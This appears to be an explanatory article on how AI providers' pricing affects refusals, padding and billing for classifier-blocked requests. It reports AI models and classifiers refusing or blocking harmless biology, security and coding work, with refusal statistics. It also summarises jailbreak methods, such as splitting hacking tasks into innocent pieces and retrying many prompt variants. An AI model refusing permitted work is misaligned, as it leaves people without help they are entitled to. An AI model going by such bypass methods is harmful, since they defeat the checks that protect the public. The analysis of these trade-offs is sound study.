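# How Token Pricing Affects Refusals, Hedging and Long Answers in AI Models

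## How AI use is priced, and what a provider earns from a longer answer

Large language models are AI systems that read text and write text in reply. Running a leading model takes expensive hardware and a lot of electricity, so most people and firms rent access from a provider, a company that runs the model for them. Providers charge by the amount of text, by the message, by the month or by the result. The pricing method determines who pays when a model refuses a harmless request, adds unnecessary warnings or writes three paragraphs where one would do, and whether the provider has a financial reason to fix these problems.

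### Tokens and list prices

Providers usually charge by the token, a piece of text that is often a word or part of a word. *Pricing*, a guide for software developers from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, gives a rule of thumb of about four characters, or three quarters of a word, per English token. An average web page is about 2,500 tokens. Counts vary with the language and the kind of text, and companies split text differently, so two providers with the same price per token can charge different amounts for the same page.

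Under metered pricing, the provider counts both input and output tokens. Input tokens are everything the model reads, including the question, attached documents, the developer's standing instructions and the conversation so far. Output tokens are what the model writes, usually including the reasoning tokens it generates while working out an answer, which users mostly don't see.

Providers also give a discount on text they have processed before. If a customer sends the same long document with every request, the provider can keep the processed form in a prompt cache and charge a fraction of the input price to read it again. For most of its models, Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text for five minutes and a tenth of the input price for each later reading, so caching saves the customer money after one reuse.

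Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* give these standard prices for early December 2026, in dollars per million tokens:

| Model | Input | Cached input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 8.00 | 0.20 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 8.00 | 0.40 | 40.00 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (OpenAI) | 2.00 | 0.10 | 10.00 |
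| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 4.00 | 0.20 | 20.00 |

Output costs five times as much as input in every row. Prices change often. Until the end of November, Google Cloud gave customers credits worth half of what they spent on Gemini 4 Carbon. The slightly older flagships, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both launched at $10 for input and $50 for output, and OpenAI still lists GPT-6 Astra at that price. Many customers don't pay the standard rate. Anthropic, for example, charges half price for jobs that can wait and negotiates discounts with large buyers.

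Over a longer period cheap models have become very cheap. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, traced input prices from $60 per million tokens for OpenAI's GPT-3 in June 2020 to $0.10 for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in February 2025. Du found no comparable steady fall among the most capable models. (The curves in that study fit loosely for every class of model, so the end points deserve more trust than the rates of decline.)

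In a sample bill from Anthropic, an hour of coding with Claude Opus 5 uses 50,000 input tokens, at $5 per million, and 15,000 output tokens, at $25 per million. The input costs 25 cents and the output 37.5 cents, with another 8 cents for running time. If 40,000 of the input tokens come from the cache, the input charge drops to 7 cents, and output then makes up about 70% of the bill. The more input a customer caches, the more the bill depends on the length of the model's output.

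### Charging by the message, the month or the result

A provider can instead charge a fixed price per message, regardless of the reply's length. OpenAI used to charge some large organisations this way for ChatGPT, at a rate that depended on the model and the number of messages. It has since moved some of them to token rates. Other business customers buy prepaid credits, which work like message pricing if the provider deducts a fixed number per message, and like metered pricing if it deducts them according to the tokens used.

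Individuals more often pay a flat monthly fee for use up to some limit. On ChatGPT plans, for example, OpenAI limits use over five-hour and weekly periods. Google gives developers free tokens on a limited set of models and uses what they send to improve its products. Under outcome-based pricing, the customer pays only when the model produces an agreed result, such as a resolved support case.

### Refusals, hedges and verbosity

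A model refusal is a reply in which the model itself declines to help. For example, a user asks how to kill a frozen computer program and the model replies, "I can't help with killing." A classifier block happens when a separate automated check stops a request or an output, as when a student asks how vaccine makers weaken a virus and the check stops the question before the model can answer. Both requests are harmless, so both cases are false positives. Sometimes a block triggers a fallback, in which another model, usually a less capable one, takes over. Anthropic hands many of the biology and cybersecurity questions that its checks flag on Fable 5.2 to its Opus models.

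A hedge is wording that signals uncertainty or limits a claim. A useful example is "This is probably a sprain, but only an X-ray can rule out a fracture." A boilerplate caveat, such as "Consult a professional before changing your diet" under a pancake recipe, tells the user nothing relevant to their question.

Verbosity is length beyond what a correct, clear and sufficient answer needs. A verbose model asked for the capital of Australia names Canberra, then goes on to describe the rivalry between Sydney and Melbourne. Some questions need two thousand words, so a token count alone cannot show that an answer is verbose.

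### The provider's profit on an answer

Suppose an answer has *n* output tokens, the price is *p* per token, and serving each token costs the provider *c* in hardware time and electricity. We leave out the input because it is the same however long the answer is. For a subscription, let *F* be the monthly fee and *N* the number of tokens the subscriber uses in the month.

| Scheme | Provider's profit | Change from one more token |
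|---|---|---|
| Metered | (*p* − *c*)*n* | gains *p* − *c* |
| Message at a fixed price *m* | *m* − *cn* | loses *c* |
| Flat subscription | *F* − *cN* | loses *c* |

With metered pricing, every extra token adds to profit as long as its price exceeds the cost of serving it, whether or not the token is useful to the reader. With message pricing, the revenue from each message is fixed, so a longer answer reduces profit. A subscription works the same way over a month, up to the usage limit. Neither fixed scheme favours the right length, though, because on cost alone the provider earns most from one-word replies and from subscribers who don't use the service.

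The formulas treat cost as proportional to length. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption, based on studies of energy use and its own measurements, and counts only the energy the chips consume. In practice, *c* also depends on how busy the hardware is. An extra token on an idle machine costs little more than the electricity, while on a full machine it displaces a token that another customer would have paid for.

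### A worked example

GPT-6 Astra costs $50 per million output tokens. If an answer that needs 300 tokens grows to 450, the extra 150 tokens cost a metered user $0.0075, or $7,500 over a million such answers.

If serving costs $10 per million tokens, the metered provider keeps $40 per million on the extra text and gains $0.006 per answer. On a flat plan, the subscriber pays nothing more and the provider loses $0.0015. If the extra text is worthless, the user and provider together lose $0.0015 under either plan, which is the cost of the computing. Pricing determines how that loss is divided, and under metered pricing the user bears all of it and also pays for the provider's gain.

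The $10 serving cost is an assumption, and providers do not publish the real figure. As a rough check, the research firm Sacra reports that Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, which puts that spending at about 58% of revenue. This share is probably too high for the example, because the spending covers more than serving customers. Using it anyway gives a serving cost of about $29 per million tokens. At that cost, the metered provider still gains, but only about $0.003 per answer, and the flat-plan loss grows to about $0.0044.

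How much a provider earns from a longer answer depends more on the model than on the profit margin. OpenAI charges business customers $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, so the same padding adds $75 to the price of a million answers.

In a long conversation, the extra text is also billed as input, because the model processes earlier replies again at each turn. At GPT-6 Astra's price of $10 per million input tokens, the 150 extra tokens would add $0.015 over ten further turns, twice the original overcharge. With a working cache, the figure is closer to $0.003.

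### Future custom

The arithmetic so far covers a single answer, but a provider also hopes to profit from the user's later business, which padding can reduce. Lengthening an answer therefore raises total profit only if the extra profit on that answer exceeds the expected loss of profit from later business.

In the example, a customer who buys a million 300-token answers a year brings in $12,000 of profit at the assumed serving cost. If the answers were padded to 450 tokens, the same customer would bring in $18,000. If every customer were like this one, padding would raise total profit as long as it drove away less than a third of them.

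A provider that can pad its answers without losing customers could instead raise its price. Charging $75 per million tokens for the original 300-token answer would bring in the same extra $7,500 as padding, without the $1,500 in additional computing. Padding is therefore more profitable than an open price rise only if customers are slower to notice longer answers than higher prices.

Customers with large bills have reason to check their token counts. Sacra attributes 74% of Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026 to about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000. For people who read the answers themselves, longer answers also take more time. The extra 150 tokens are about 112 words, or half a minute's reading. For an employee paid $30 an hour, that is 25 cents of working time, more than thirty times the token charge.

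Some evidence suggests that irritated customers go elsewhere, though it concerns blocked requests more than long answers. In Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, Joseph Perla, the founder of a company that routes requests between competing models, said that his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because its safety checks kept intervening. Perla has an interest in saying this, because his business depends on people wanting to switch. Still, services like his make switching easy, and the easier it is, the more future business a provider risks losing by padding its answers.

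The risk of losing customers matters even more for a provider with large fixed costs. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, notes from the company's filing for its stock market listing that it owes billions for computing, while its customers can leave at any time. If they left, it would still owe the money. The same fixed commitments make an extra token cheap to serve when there is spare capacity, which raises the immediate gain from longer answers billed by the token. These two effects work in opposite directions, and the formulas do not determine which is larger.

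Under a fixed fee, by contrast, the prospect of repeat business stops the provider from making answers too short, since a subscriber who keeps getting one-line replies will cancel.

### One party pays, the other sees more

Economists call this kind of arrangement a principal-agent problem. The principal pays for work, and the agent does it, chooses how much effort to put in, and sees more of what happened than the principal does. For example, a car owner can read the invoice from a garage that bills by the hour but cannot easily tell whether the job needed the four hours billed.

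Artola Velasco and colleagues describe the user of a language model as the principal and the provider as the agent. The user's benefit is the value of the text minus its price, and the provider's is the price minus the cost of producing the text. They point out that in the textbook case the principal normally designs the contract to align the agent's interests with their own, whereas here the provider sets the pricing scheme alone and the user accepts it or goes elsewhere.

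They worry about providers that report more tokens than the model produced. Padding is less hidden, since the user can see the whole text. But the user can't compare that text with the shorter answer the same model could have given, or tell whether the length came from a commercial decision or was a by-product of how the company trained the model.

A fixed fee reverses the incentive, since the provider saves money by giving briefer answers, doing less reasoning or substituting a cheaper model under the same name. Subscribers have as much trouble detecting this as metered customers have detecting padding. Artola Velasco and colleagues note that metered users also face the risk of a hidden cheaper model, and they cite a proposal by Saig and colleagues to address it by paying for performance.

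## Who pays when a request is refused

Refusing a request costs the provider money, because a model or a classifier has to process the request first. Whether the customer pays for that processing depends on what stopped the request and how much of the answer the model had already generated.

Suppose a vaccine researcher attaches published papers totaling 100,000 tokens, about as much text as forty web pages, and asks for a summary. The model costs $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, the prices given in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The request is harmless, but it can still fail in three ways.

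A classifier may block the request before the model produces any output. The researcher then gets an empty reply, and the provider charges either nothing or $1.00 for the input.

A classifier may also stop the response midway, after 2,000 tokens of the summary have appeared. If the provider charges for everything up to that point, the bill is $1.10. Anthropic's guide *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard a partial answer.

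The model may instead decline in its own words, after reading all the papers and perhaps reasoning about them. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, this kind of refusal arrives as a standard text response, and text costs the usual price. The input costs $1.00, and an apology of a sentence or two costs less than a cent. If the model first uses 1,000 reasoning tokens, they add 5 cents.

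### What each provider publishes

The table is based on Anthropic's guide, Google Cloud's price list, Google's *Billing*, and developer guidance from Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft's entry dates from May 2026 and the others from the second half of that year. The last column follows from per-token pricing, since a refusal the model writes is also output.

| Provider | Blocked before any output | Blocked midway | Declined in the model's own words |
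|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Free, except in three categories | Customer pays for the input and the output already sent | Normal price |
| OpenAI | No output appears; charge for input unclear | Unclear | Normal price |
| Google | Free if it returns an error; otherwise unclear | Input only on some older models; unclear on current ones | Normal price |
| Microsoft Azure | Depends on whether "billable processing" occurred | Same test | Normal price |

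Much of the uncertainty comes from status codes. Developers use a model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another, and every reply includes a three-digit code. A code of 200 means the request succeeded, codes in the 400s mean something was wrong with the request, and codes in the 500s mean the server failed.

Google Cloud charges only for requests that return a 200 code. Google says requests that fail with a 400 or 500 error are free but still count against the customer's quota. A blocked prompt may still be charged, because Google Cloud returns a response that gives the reason for the block and contains no answer. If that response has a 200 code, the rule that makes errors free doesn't cover it. The rule is clearer for some older models, where Google charges only for the input when a filter removes the response.

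Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, handles blocks differently. Microsoft's *Content filtering* explains that a blocked prompt produces a 400 error, while a filtered answer ends with a marker showing that the filter cut it off. In April 2026 Microsoft told customers that they would pay for an unsuccessful request if the service had done any processing, and gave a 400 error from a content filter as an example. By May it had removed the example. It now says that status codes alone don't determine whether a request is billed, and that customers should treat their invoices and usage records as definitive. The new wording doesn't rule out the old charge, so customers have to trigger a block and check the bill to find out what it costs.

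An error on Azure may be billed, while a response that counts as successful on Anthropic's API may be free. Anthropic's *How do I pay for my Claude API usage?* says that failed requests aren't charged, but this doesn't cover a classifier block on Claude, which returns code 200 and therefore counts as a success.

OpenAI's position is the least clear. OpenAI may hold back an answer to run more checks when it suspects that a user is breaking its rules. If a check fails, the request stops and the user sees no tokens. The customer could still owe money for the input, or for text that the model wrote and OpenAI withheld. An unofficial reply in *Content filtered and charging*, on the company's forum, states that customers are charged for the tokens in refusals written by the model, and suggests running OpenAI's free moderation check on a request before sending it.

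### How Anthropic's rule changed

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it did not charge customers for requests blocked before any output. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, told developers that this applied to all the company's production models. They also called the new model's safeguards, which covered offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, "deliberately conservative". The safeguards sometimes stopped harmless technical work because Anthropic had made it a priority that they be hard to bypass.

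By the autumn Anthropic had five named categories and charged for blocks in three of them:

| Category | What the classifier looks for | Block before any output |
|---|---|---|
| "cyber" | Help with malware or breaking into systems | Free |
| "general_harms" | Other breaches of the usage policy | Free |
| "bio" | Help with biological harm, such as dangerous lab methods | Billed |
| "frontier_llm" | Help with developing competing AI models | Billed |
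| "reasoning_extraction" | Requests to write out the model's internal reasoning | Billed |

A block that fits no named category is free as well. Every block, free or not, counts against the customer's rate limits, which cap how much they can send in a short period. The usage record lists the tokens of free blocks, so a developer who adds up all the listed tokens will overestimate the bill.

Anthropic says it charges in order to disrupt large-scale attempts to bypass its safeguards. It chose the three categories because, as of September, it measured "low volumes of false positives" in them. It says the list may change as it keeps measuring.

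However, a small number of mistaken blocks can still be a large share of all blocks. If a classifier stops 100 biology requests a day and 50 of them are harmless, the errors are few for a company of Anthropic's size, but half of the blocks customers pay for would be mistakes. The guide gives no figures that show whether the share is high or low, but it does acknowledge that beneficial life sciences work and benign machine learning work can trigger the billed categories.

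The "reasoning_extraction" category can catch people who don't know they are asking for anything sensitive. A common trigger is a template that tells the model to fill in a "reasoning" field before its answer. The wording may be in a developer's standing instructions or a software tool's description, where it is easy to miss. If a developer ran such a template over 10,000 documents of 5,000 tokens each, and the classifier blocked every request, the developer would pay $500 at $10 per million tokens and get no output. The developer can fix the problem by asking for a short explanation instead.

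The "frontier_llm" category enforces a restriction in Anthropic's commercial terms. Charging for those blocks therefore helps protect the company's business from competitors rather than keep dangerous knowledge from people who might misuse it.

### Falling back to another model

Anthropic's main remedy for a mistaken block is to let another model answer. In the simplest version, the API does this by itself:

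1. The developer adds a fallback setting to the request, either "default" or a list of up to three models.
2. A classifier blocks the request on the first model.
3. The API sends the same request to the model that Anthropic recommends for that category, or to the first model on the developer's list. If that model's classifier also blocks it, the API tries the next one on the list.
4. The developer receives one response, which names the model that answered and records each attempt.

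Anthropic bills each attempt at the rates of the model that ran it. The customer pays only for the second attempt if the first was blocked before any output and the block was in a free category. Otherwise, the customer pays for both.

The API automatically falls back to a second model only after a classifier block. When the model declines in its own words, the API returns the refusal as a finished answer, so the customer pays full price and gets no automatic retry. Blocks for "reasoning_extraction" have no recommended fallback. If the second model is overloaded, the API returns the refusal with the name of a model to try directly. Anthropic doesn't offer automatic fallback for its small model Claude Haiku 5.5 or for half-price batches of non-urgent requests.

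When a block comes midway through a streamed answer, which appears as the model writes it, the second model continues from the partial text. If the answer isn't streamed, the API drops the partial text and the second model starts again, but the customer still pays for the dropped text.

After a fallback, the API records which model answered. For about an hour, it sends later requests in the same conversation straight to that model if they include the fallback setting, so the customer doesn't pay for a predictable block at every turn. But one false positive can also move an hour's work to a less capable model.

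### The fallback credit

Switching models during a long conversation has a hidden cost. A provider keeps a separate prompt cache for each model, so the second model has to process and store the whole conversation again. The customer therefore pays the price for storing text, which is much higher than the price for reading it from a cache. Bricken and colleagues explain that storing it for an hour costs twice the input price, which is more than storing it for five minutes.

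The fallback credit removes most of the difference. Automatic fallback applies it without any work by the developer, and so does an add-on in Anthropic's software kits. Developers who write their own retry have to claim it. AWS's *Fallback credit for refused requests (beta)* sets out the procedure for customers who use Claude Fable 5 through Amazon's cloud business:

1. The developer switches the feature on in the original request.
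2. If Fable 5 refuses, the response contains a one-time code. The code is missing if the original request did not use a cache, since there is then nothing to refund.
3. Within five minutes, the developer sends the request to the second model with the code attached. The instructions, messages and tool descriptions must match the original exactly. The developer may add the partial answer from a midway block, so that the second model can continue it.
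4. The provider credits the cost of storing the text that the two requests share.

If the code has expired or the developer has changed a word, the API returns an error. The developer can then retry without the code at full price.

If a cached conversation is 100,000 tokens long and the second model is priced at $5 per million tokens, reading the conversation costs the customer 5 cents with the credit. Without the credit, storing it costs about 63 cents for a five-minute cache or $1.00 for a one-hour cache. Customers get no credit when a request is blocked on Claude Haiku 5.5 or in a batch, so they pay one of these higher prices if they store the conversation again.

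With the credit, a free block can lower the bill. If the first model, at $10 and $50 per million tokens, had read this conversation from its cache and written a 1,000-token answer, the customer would have paid 15 cents. If it instead blocks the request in a free category and a $5 and $25 model writes an answer of the same length, the customer pays 7.5 cents. In a billed category, the customer also pays 10 cents for the first model to read the conversation, for a total of 17.5 cents, which is more than an answer from the first, better model would have cost.

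### Complaints about paying for nothing

Users have complained about these charges on company forums for several years. Each post is one person's account, and none of them shows how common the problem is.

The most detailed complaint concerns Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. In a post titled *Issue* on Google's developer forum, a user wrote that the earlier Gemini 3 Pro blocked unsafe prompts before the model ran and used no tokens. With 3.1 Pro, the user said, Google instead adds a hidden safety instruction to the request, then charges for that instruction, the model's reasoning and the polite refusal it writes. The user proposed that Google label such replies and stop billing for them. Google did not answer in the thread.

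The claim about a hidden instruction is the user's inference, and nothing else in the thread supports it. The billing claim is easier to believe because it follows from the general rule. If a provider replaces a filter with a model that writes its own refusals, the cost of refusing moves from the provider to the customer, whatever the reason for the change. Google might have had a good reason, since a model can explain why it won't do something or help with the harmless part of a request, which a filter can't.

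A second complaint involves Sora, OpenAI's video generator. In the forum thread *Credits charged for pre-compute moderation blocks?*, a user who had bought $50 of credits reported losing several of them to requests that the filter rejected almost at once. The user saw some justification for a charge when the filter stops a nearly finished video, because OpenAI has by then done most of the computing, but none when it rejects the prompt itself. Another forum member offered to pass the case to OpenAI's staff and asked for a request number, which the user didn't have to hand. The thread ends without a decision on the charges, and the Sora product has been unavailable since April 26, according to OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026).

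*Openai keeps billing me for failed requests*, from December 2024, reports a larger bill of over $100 for batches that OpenAI rejected because it flagged the prompts as possible policy violations. The customer asked about a refund. Under its current terms, OpenAI reviews used credits only in cases of a verified billing correction or confirmed unauthorised use, so a customer with a bill like this would need OpenAI to agree that charging for the blocked batches was a billing error.

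Google's video tools have drawn similar objections. In May 2026, *Omni Flash video generation is currently not usable* objected to paying credits when an automatic filter blocked harmless artistic content, and asked for automatic refunds. In *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a developer who had found no explicit answer in the documentation asked Google whether it bills for blocked prompts.

Kaiber, a video service that offers several companies' models, automatically refunds all the credits spent on a generation that fails moderation. It also warns users that the models may block a request even if nothing in it seems inappropriate. At least one seller can therefore afford automatic refunds, though video credits are a different product from text tokens, and Kaiber may face fewer deliberate attacks than a leading AI company.

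### What a false positive costs

The token charge is the easiest part of the cost to see. For the vaccine researcher, it ranges from nothing to $1.10. Retrying on a model that charges $5 per million input tokens adds 50 cents to reread the papers, if none of the input was cached, and 2.5 cents for a 1,000-token summary.

A delay can easily cost more than that. If fallback is automatic, the user waits for the failed attempt and then for the second model to start. Otherwise, somebody has to notice the refusal and decide what to do. At the $30 an hour used earlier for an employee's time, two minutes spent trying to understand an empty reply cost as much as the most expensive block before any output. Reporting the error takes longer. OpenAI suggests clicking the thumbs-down button. If it keeps blocking clearly harmless requests, it asks users to contact support with the exact safety message and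 the model's name.

The second model may do just as well on a routine summary, but on a hard problem it may make a mistake that the first model would have avoided, and the customer may not find out until much later. The second model also can't normally use the first model's reasoning. If the first model used 10,000 reasoning tokens at $50 per million before its response was blocked midway, the customer has paid 50 cents for work that the second model must repeat.

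Losing the work already done can be the most expensive part of a refusal, particularly when software calls the model with no one watching. A refused request in a batch is labelled as succeeded, so a monitoring system that counts errors will miss it, and an overnight job can appear to finish cleanly with some answers missing. Anthropic advises developers to track refusals separately for this reason. A single step can also produce several refusals if an AI agent has handed parts of the task to other agents, and each of those agents needs its own fallback setting.

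A refusal can also disrupt the rest of a conversation. After a block, Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the message that caused it or to clear the history, because otherwise the refusals will continue. A user who has spent an hour explaining a project may have to start again. In cybersecurity, OpenAI may temporarily withdraw a customer's access to some models if it detects enough suspicious activity in their traffic, and legitimate security firms generate that kind of traffic.

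In *Azure OpenAI API*, a post on Microsoft's support forum, dw-eastwind (2026) described building a system that quotes prices for industrial safety equipment. The content filter rejected a routine product search during testing. The tokens in one product search cost next to nothing, so a supplier's main losses would be the developer's time and, had the system been in use, perhaps a customer who didn't get a quote.

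The token charge for wrongly blocked requests is small when averaged over all requests. If a provider wrongly blocked one in a thousand of a customer's 100,000-token requests, and charged $1.00 each time, the average cost would be a tenth of a cent per request. But the errors mostly affect biologists, security specialists and AI researchers, whose ordinary work resembles what the classifiers are designed to detect.

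### Should a block be free?

One reason to charge for blocked requests is that attackers then pay for every attempt to get past safeguards. An attacker can write a program that sends thousands of versions of a forbidden request until one gets through. If blocked requests are free, the attacker pays only for the one that succeeds.

Charging for refused requests deters people more when their prompts are long. At $10 per million tokens, a 500-token attempt costs half a cent, so 10,000 attempts cost $50. That would deter a bored teenager but hardly a criminal group or a rival company, and someone using a stolen account pays nothing. With 100,000-token prompts, the same number of attempts costs $10,000. The charge therefore works best against people who need long prompts or a huge number of them, such as a company trying to copy a model's reasoning in bulk. Rate limits and account bans probably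 do more to stop a patient attacker who uses short prompts, and rate limits already apply to refused requests that aren't charged.

Honest customers also pay the charge, in proportion to the length of their documents. The vaccine researcher pays as much for one request blocked by mistake as an attacker pays for 200 short attempts.

The opposing argument is that whoever makes the error should bear its cost. The provider designs the classifier, decides how cautious it should be and can see its mistakes across millions of requests. The customer can do none of this. If the provider doesn't charge for requests it wrongly refuses, it loses that revenue and still pays to run the check, which gives it a small but steady reason to improve the classifier. If it does charge, it collects the input price despite the error, and the risk of losing the customer becomes its main reason to fix the problem.

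This argument is weaker where the customer can prevent the block. Someone whose template asks for a "reasoning" field can change the template, and a charge gives them a reason to do it promptly. The argument is much stronger for biology, because a researcher who works on viruses can't describe the work without mentioning viruses. Charging them only gives them a reason to use another company's model.

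Anthropic's compromise is to charge for blocks in categories where it believes errors are rare, which limits how much wrongly blocked customers pay. If 1% of the blocks in a category are false positives, and all the blocked prompts are of similar length, then $1 of every $100 collected comes from customers who did nothing wrong. If 30% are false positives, those customers pay $30. The same reasoning supports leaving "cyber" free, even though attackers have a strong motive to probe that category, because security professionals would otherwise pay for many of the mistakes. But the case for this policy depends on the share of blocks that are wrong, and Anthropic has published only that the volume is low.

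A provider could also distinguish honest customers from attackers by how often they trigger a block. An honest customer might trigger a few blocks a month, while an automated attack triggers thousands a day. The provider could give each customer a monthly allowance of free blocks in every category and charge for each one after that. Most honest customers, including the researcher with one blocked summary, would then pay nothing for blocks, but attackers would still be charged. Attackers could spread their attempts over many accounts, so the provider would need to watch for that, and a busy biology laboratory might use up its allowance in a week.

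## Why AI companies raise or lower refusal rates

Charging for blocked requests gives a company almost no reason to block more of them, because the fees are tiny next to the business it could lose. Suppose a customer spends $1 million a year on Claude Fable 5. PitchBook (2026) counts more than 1,000 Anthropic customers who spend more than that. At $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, a request with 10,000 input tokens and 2,000 output tokens costs 20 cents. If that is a typical request, the customer sends five million a year.

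Suppose Anthropic wrongly blocks 1% of these requests before any output and still charges for the input. It collects $5,000. Answering them would have brought in $10,000, of which about $4,200 would have been profit at the 42% margin that Sacra's figures imply. Even if the whole $5,000 were profit, blocking would earn only $800 more than answering. The customer brings in about $420,000 a year in profit, so the gain disappears if the blocks drive away one such customer in 525.

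Evidence that refusals drive customers away is mostly anecdotal. But when Anthropic eased its checks in September 2026, Axios counted the change, along with lower prices and new privacy options, among the company's efforts to keep customers.

Other risks give a company reason to refuse more. Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, reports that Anthropic spent 93 of the 335 pages in its stock market listing filing on what could go wrong. One risk is that its models could improve faster than its safeguards, leading to safety incidents, government intervention or a damaged reputation. But Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* advises investors to watch whether stronger safeguards slow releases or limit what the company earns from its best models.

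### Where to draw the line

A safety classifier estimates how likely a request is to be harmful, and the company decides how high that estimate must be before it blocks the request. A lower threshold stops more harmful requests and also more harmless ones. Let *p* be the probability that a request is harmful, *H* the damage if the model answers a harmful one, and *B* the cost of blocking a harmless one. Blocking is worthwhile when the expected damage exceeds the expected nuisance:

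*pH* > (1 − *p*)*B*, which is the same as *p* > *B* / (*B* + *H*)

If a mistaken block costs $1, the value of two minutes of an employee's time, and a harmful answer does $99 of damage, the company should block anything with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If the damage is $1 million, the threshold drops to about one in a million, and few questions about viruses are that clearly safe. This calculation assumes that an attacker can't get the same help elsewhere. If they can, answering does less damage and the threshold should be higher.

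But a company bears only part of either cost. Suppose it loses 10 cents of future business for each $1 of nuisance, and pays only 1% of the $1 million in damage through lawsuits, fines and lost trust. Its best threshold is then about one in 100,000, ten times more permissive than the public's. A government that shuts down a product over a minor failure has the opposite effect, because the company may lose more than the failure costs anybody else. Commercial interest can therefore produce too many refusals or too few.

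Classifiers also make mistakes, and people attack them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately blocks some requests it knows are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. A user who finds a minor jailbreak (a way around the safeguards) will usually reach only material inside this margin, which is unlikely to be dangerous. Anthropic made the margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

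### Measured refusal rates

In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the company reports how often its models refuse harmless questions on sensitive subjects, and how often they help with harmful requests. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic offers it only to vetted organisations. The test prompts cover 16 policy areas in seven languages. These are the results through the API, without any standing instructions:

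| Model | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts the model helped with |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.01% | 4.14% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 3.06% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 0.03% | 2.91% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.35% | 2.54% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.40% | 2.29% |

The models that refuse more harmless prompts also help with fewer harmful ones, although some of the neighbouring figures are too close to separate.

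The same trade-off appears within a single model. Anthropic gives Fable 5 standing instructions in its Claude app, some of which tell it to be more careful. With a near-final version of these instructions, Fable 5 refused 0.49% of the harmless prompts and helped with 1.49% of the harmful ones. Out of 10,000 prompts of each kind, the instructions caused 48 extra mistaken refusals and prevented 157 harmful answers. But real users send far more harmless prompts than harmful ones. If the ratio were 1,000 to one, Anthropic would refuse about 300 extra harmless prompts for each harmful answer it prevented.

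Refusals are also hard to count, since a model can answer part of a request. Fable 5 has a higher refusal rate on political questions than other recent Claude models, mostly because people ask it for one-sided essays. In most of these cases it still wrote something, such as a short outline followed by counterarguments. Since GPT-5 in August 2025, OpenAI has trained its models to try to give partial answers of this kind, which it calls safe completions. When a question has both harmless and harmful uses, the model may give general information and leave out the dangerous details. Google may have taken a similar approach with Gemini 3.1 Pro, if the forum complaint described earlier is right.

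A partial answer has to leave out the harmful part. Anthropic's reviewers found that when a user asked Mythos 5 for the warning signs of child grooming, the model identified the risk of misuse and added warnings but still gave specific examples of the language groomers use.

### Fable 5 at launch

These refusal rates leave out most of what annoyed Fable 5's users. Anthropic ran the test with model switching on, so an answer from the fallback model would presumably not count as a refusal. At Fable 5's launch on June 9, 2026, Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8, along with requests that its cybersecurity checks flagged. It reported that these safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

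The switches weren't spread evenly across users. A biologist would have seen them constantly, while someone planning holidays might never have seen one. If they had been spread evenly, a 5% rate would have given a user with ten sessions a week about a 40% chance of at least one switch each week.

The safeguards also affected programmers badly. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a general test of coding work, safety refusals caused a switch from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 in 20.9% of attempts. Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88.0% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8. The safeguards therefore removed about 70% of the new model's advantage over Opus 4.8 on this test, although gaps of a few points on 89 tasks are partly noise.

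In return, Fable 5 was much harder to misuse. Anthropic built an automated attacker that tried to get models to carry out short hacking tasks by breaking the work into innocent-looking pieces and starting again whenever a check stopped it. The attacker completed 73% of the tasks with Opus 4.7, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 5% with Fable 5. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, still got Fable 5 to answer single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws within a few hours. After about two more days, it could sometimes get several steps of an attack, but it could not reliably get a complete one.

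Anthropic's specific worry about biology was that its models had outperformed specialised systems at predicting how a genetic change affects the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapy researchers need this skill, but someone designing a dangerous virus might need it too.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the company blocked almost all biology requests at launch because misuse could be catastrophic, though it knew this would frustrate legitimate users. The alternative was to delay the model for weeks or months while it built a more precise classifier. Anthropic had a financial incentive to launch early, but doing so also gave people who never asked about biology a better model sooner, while biologists still had the model they were already using.

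### The government steps in

Three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

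Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit. Anthropic still trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, and it warned that the classifier would flag harmless coding and debugging more often. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

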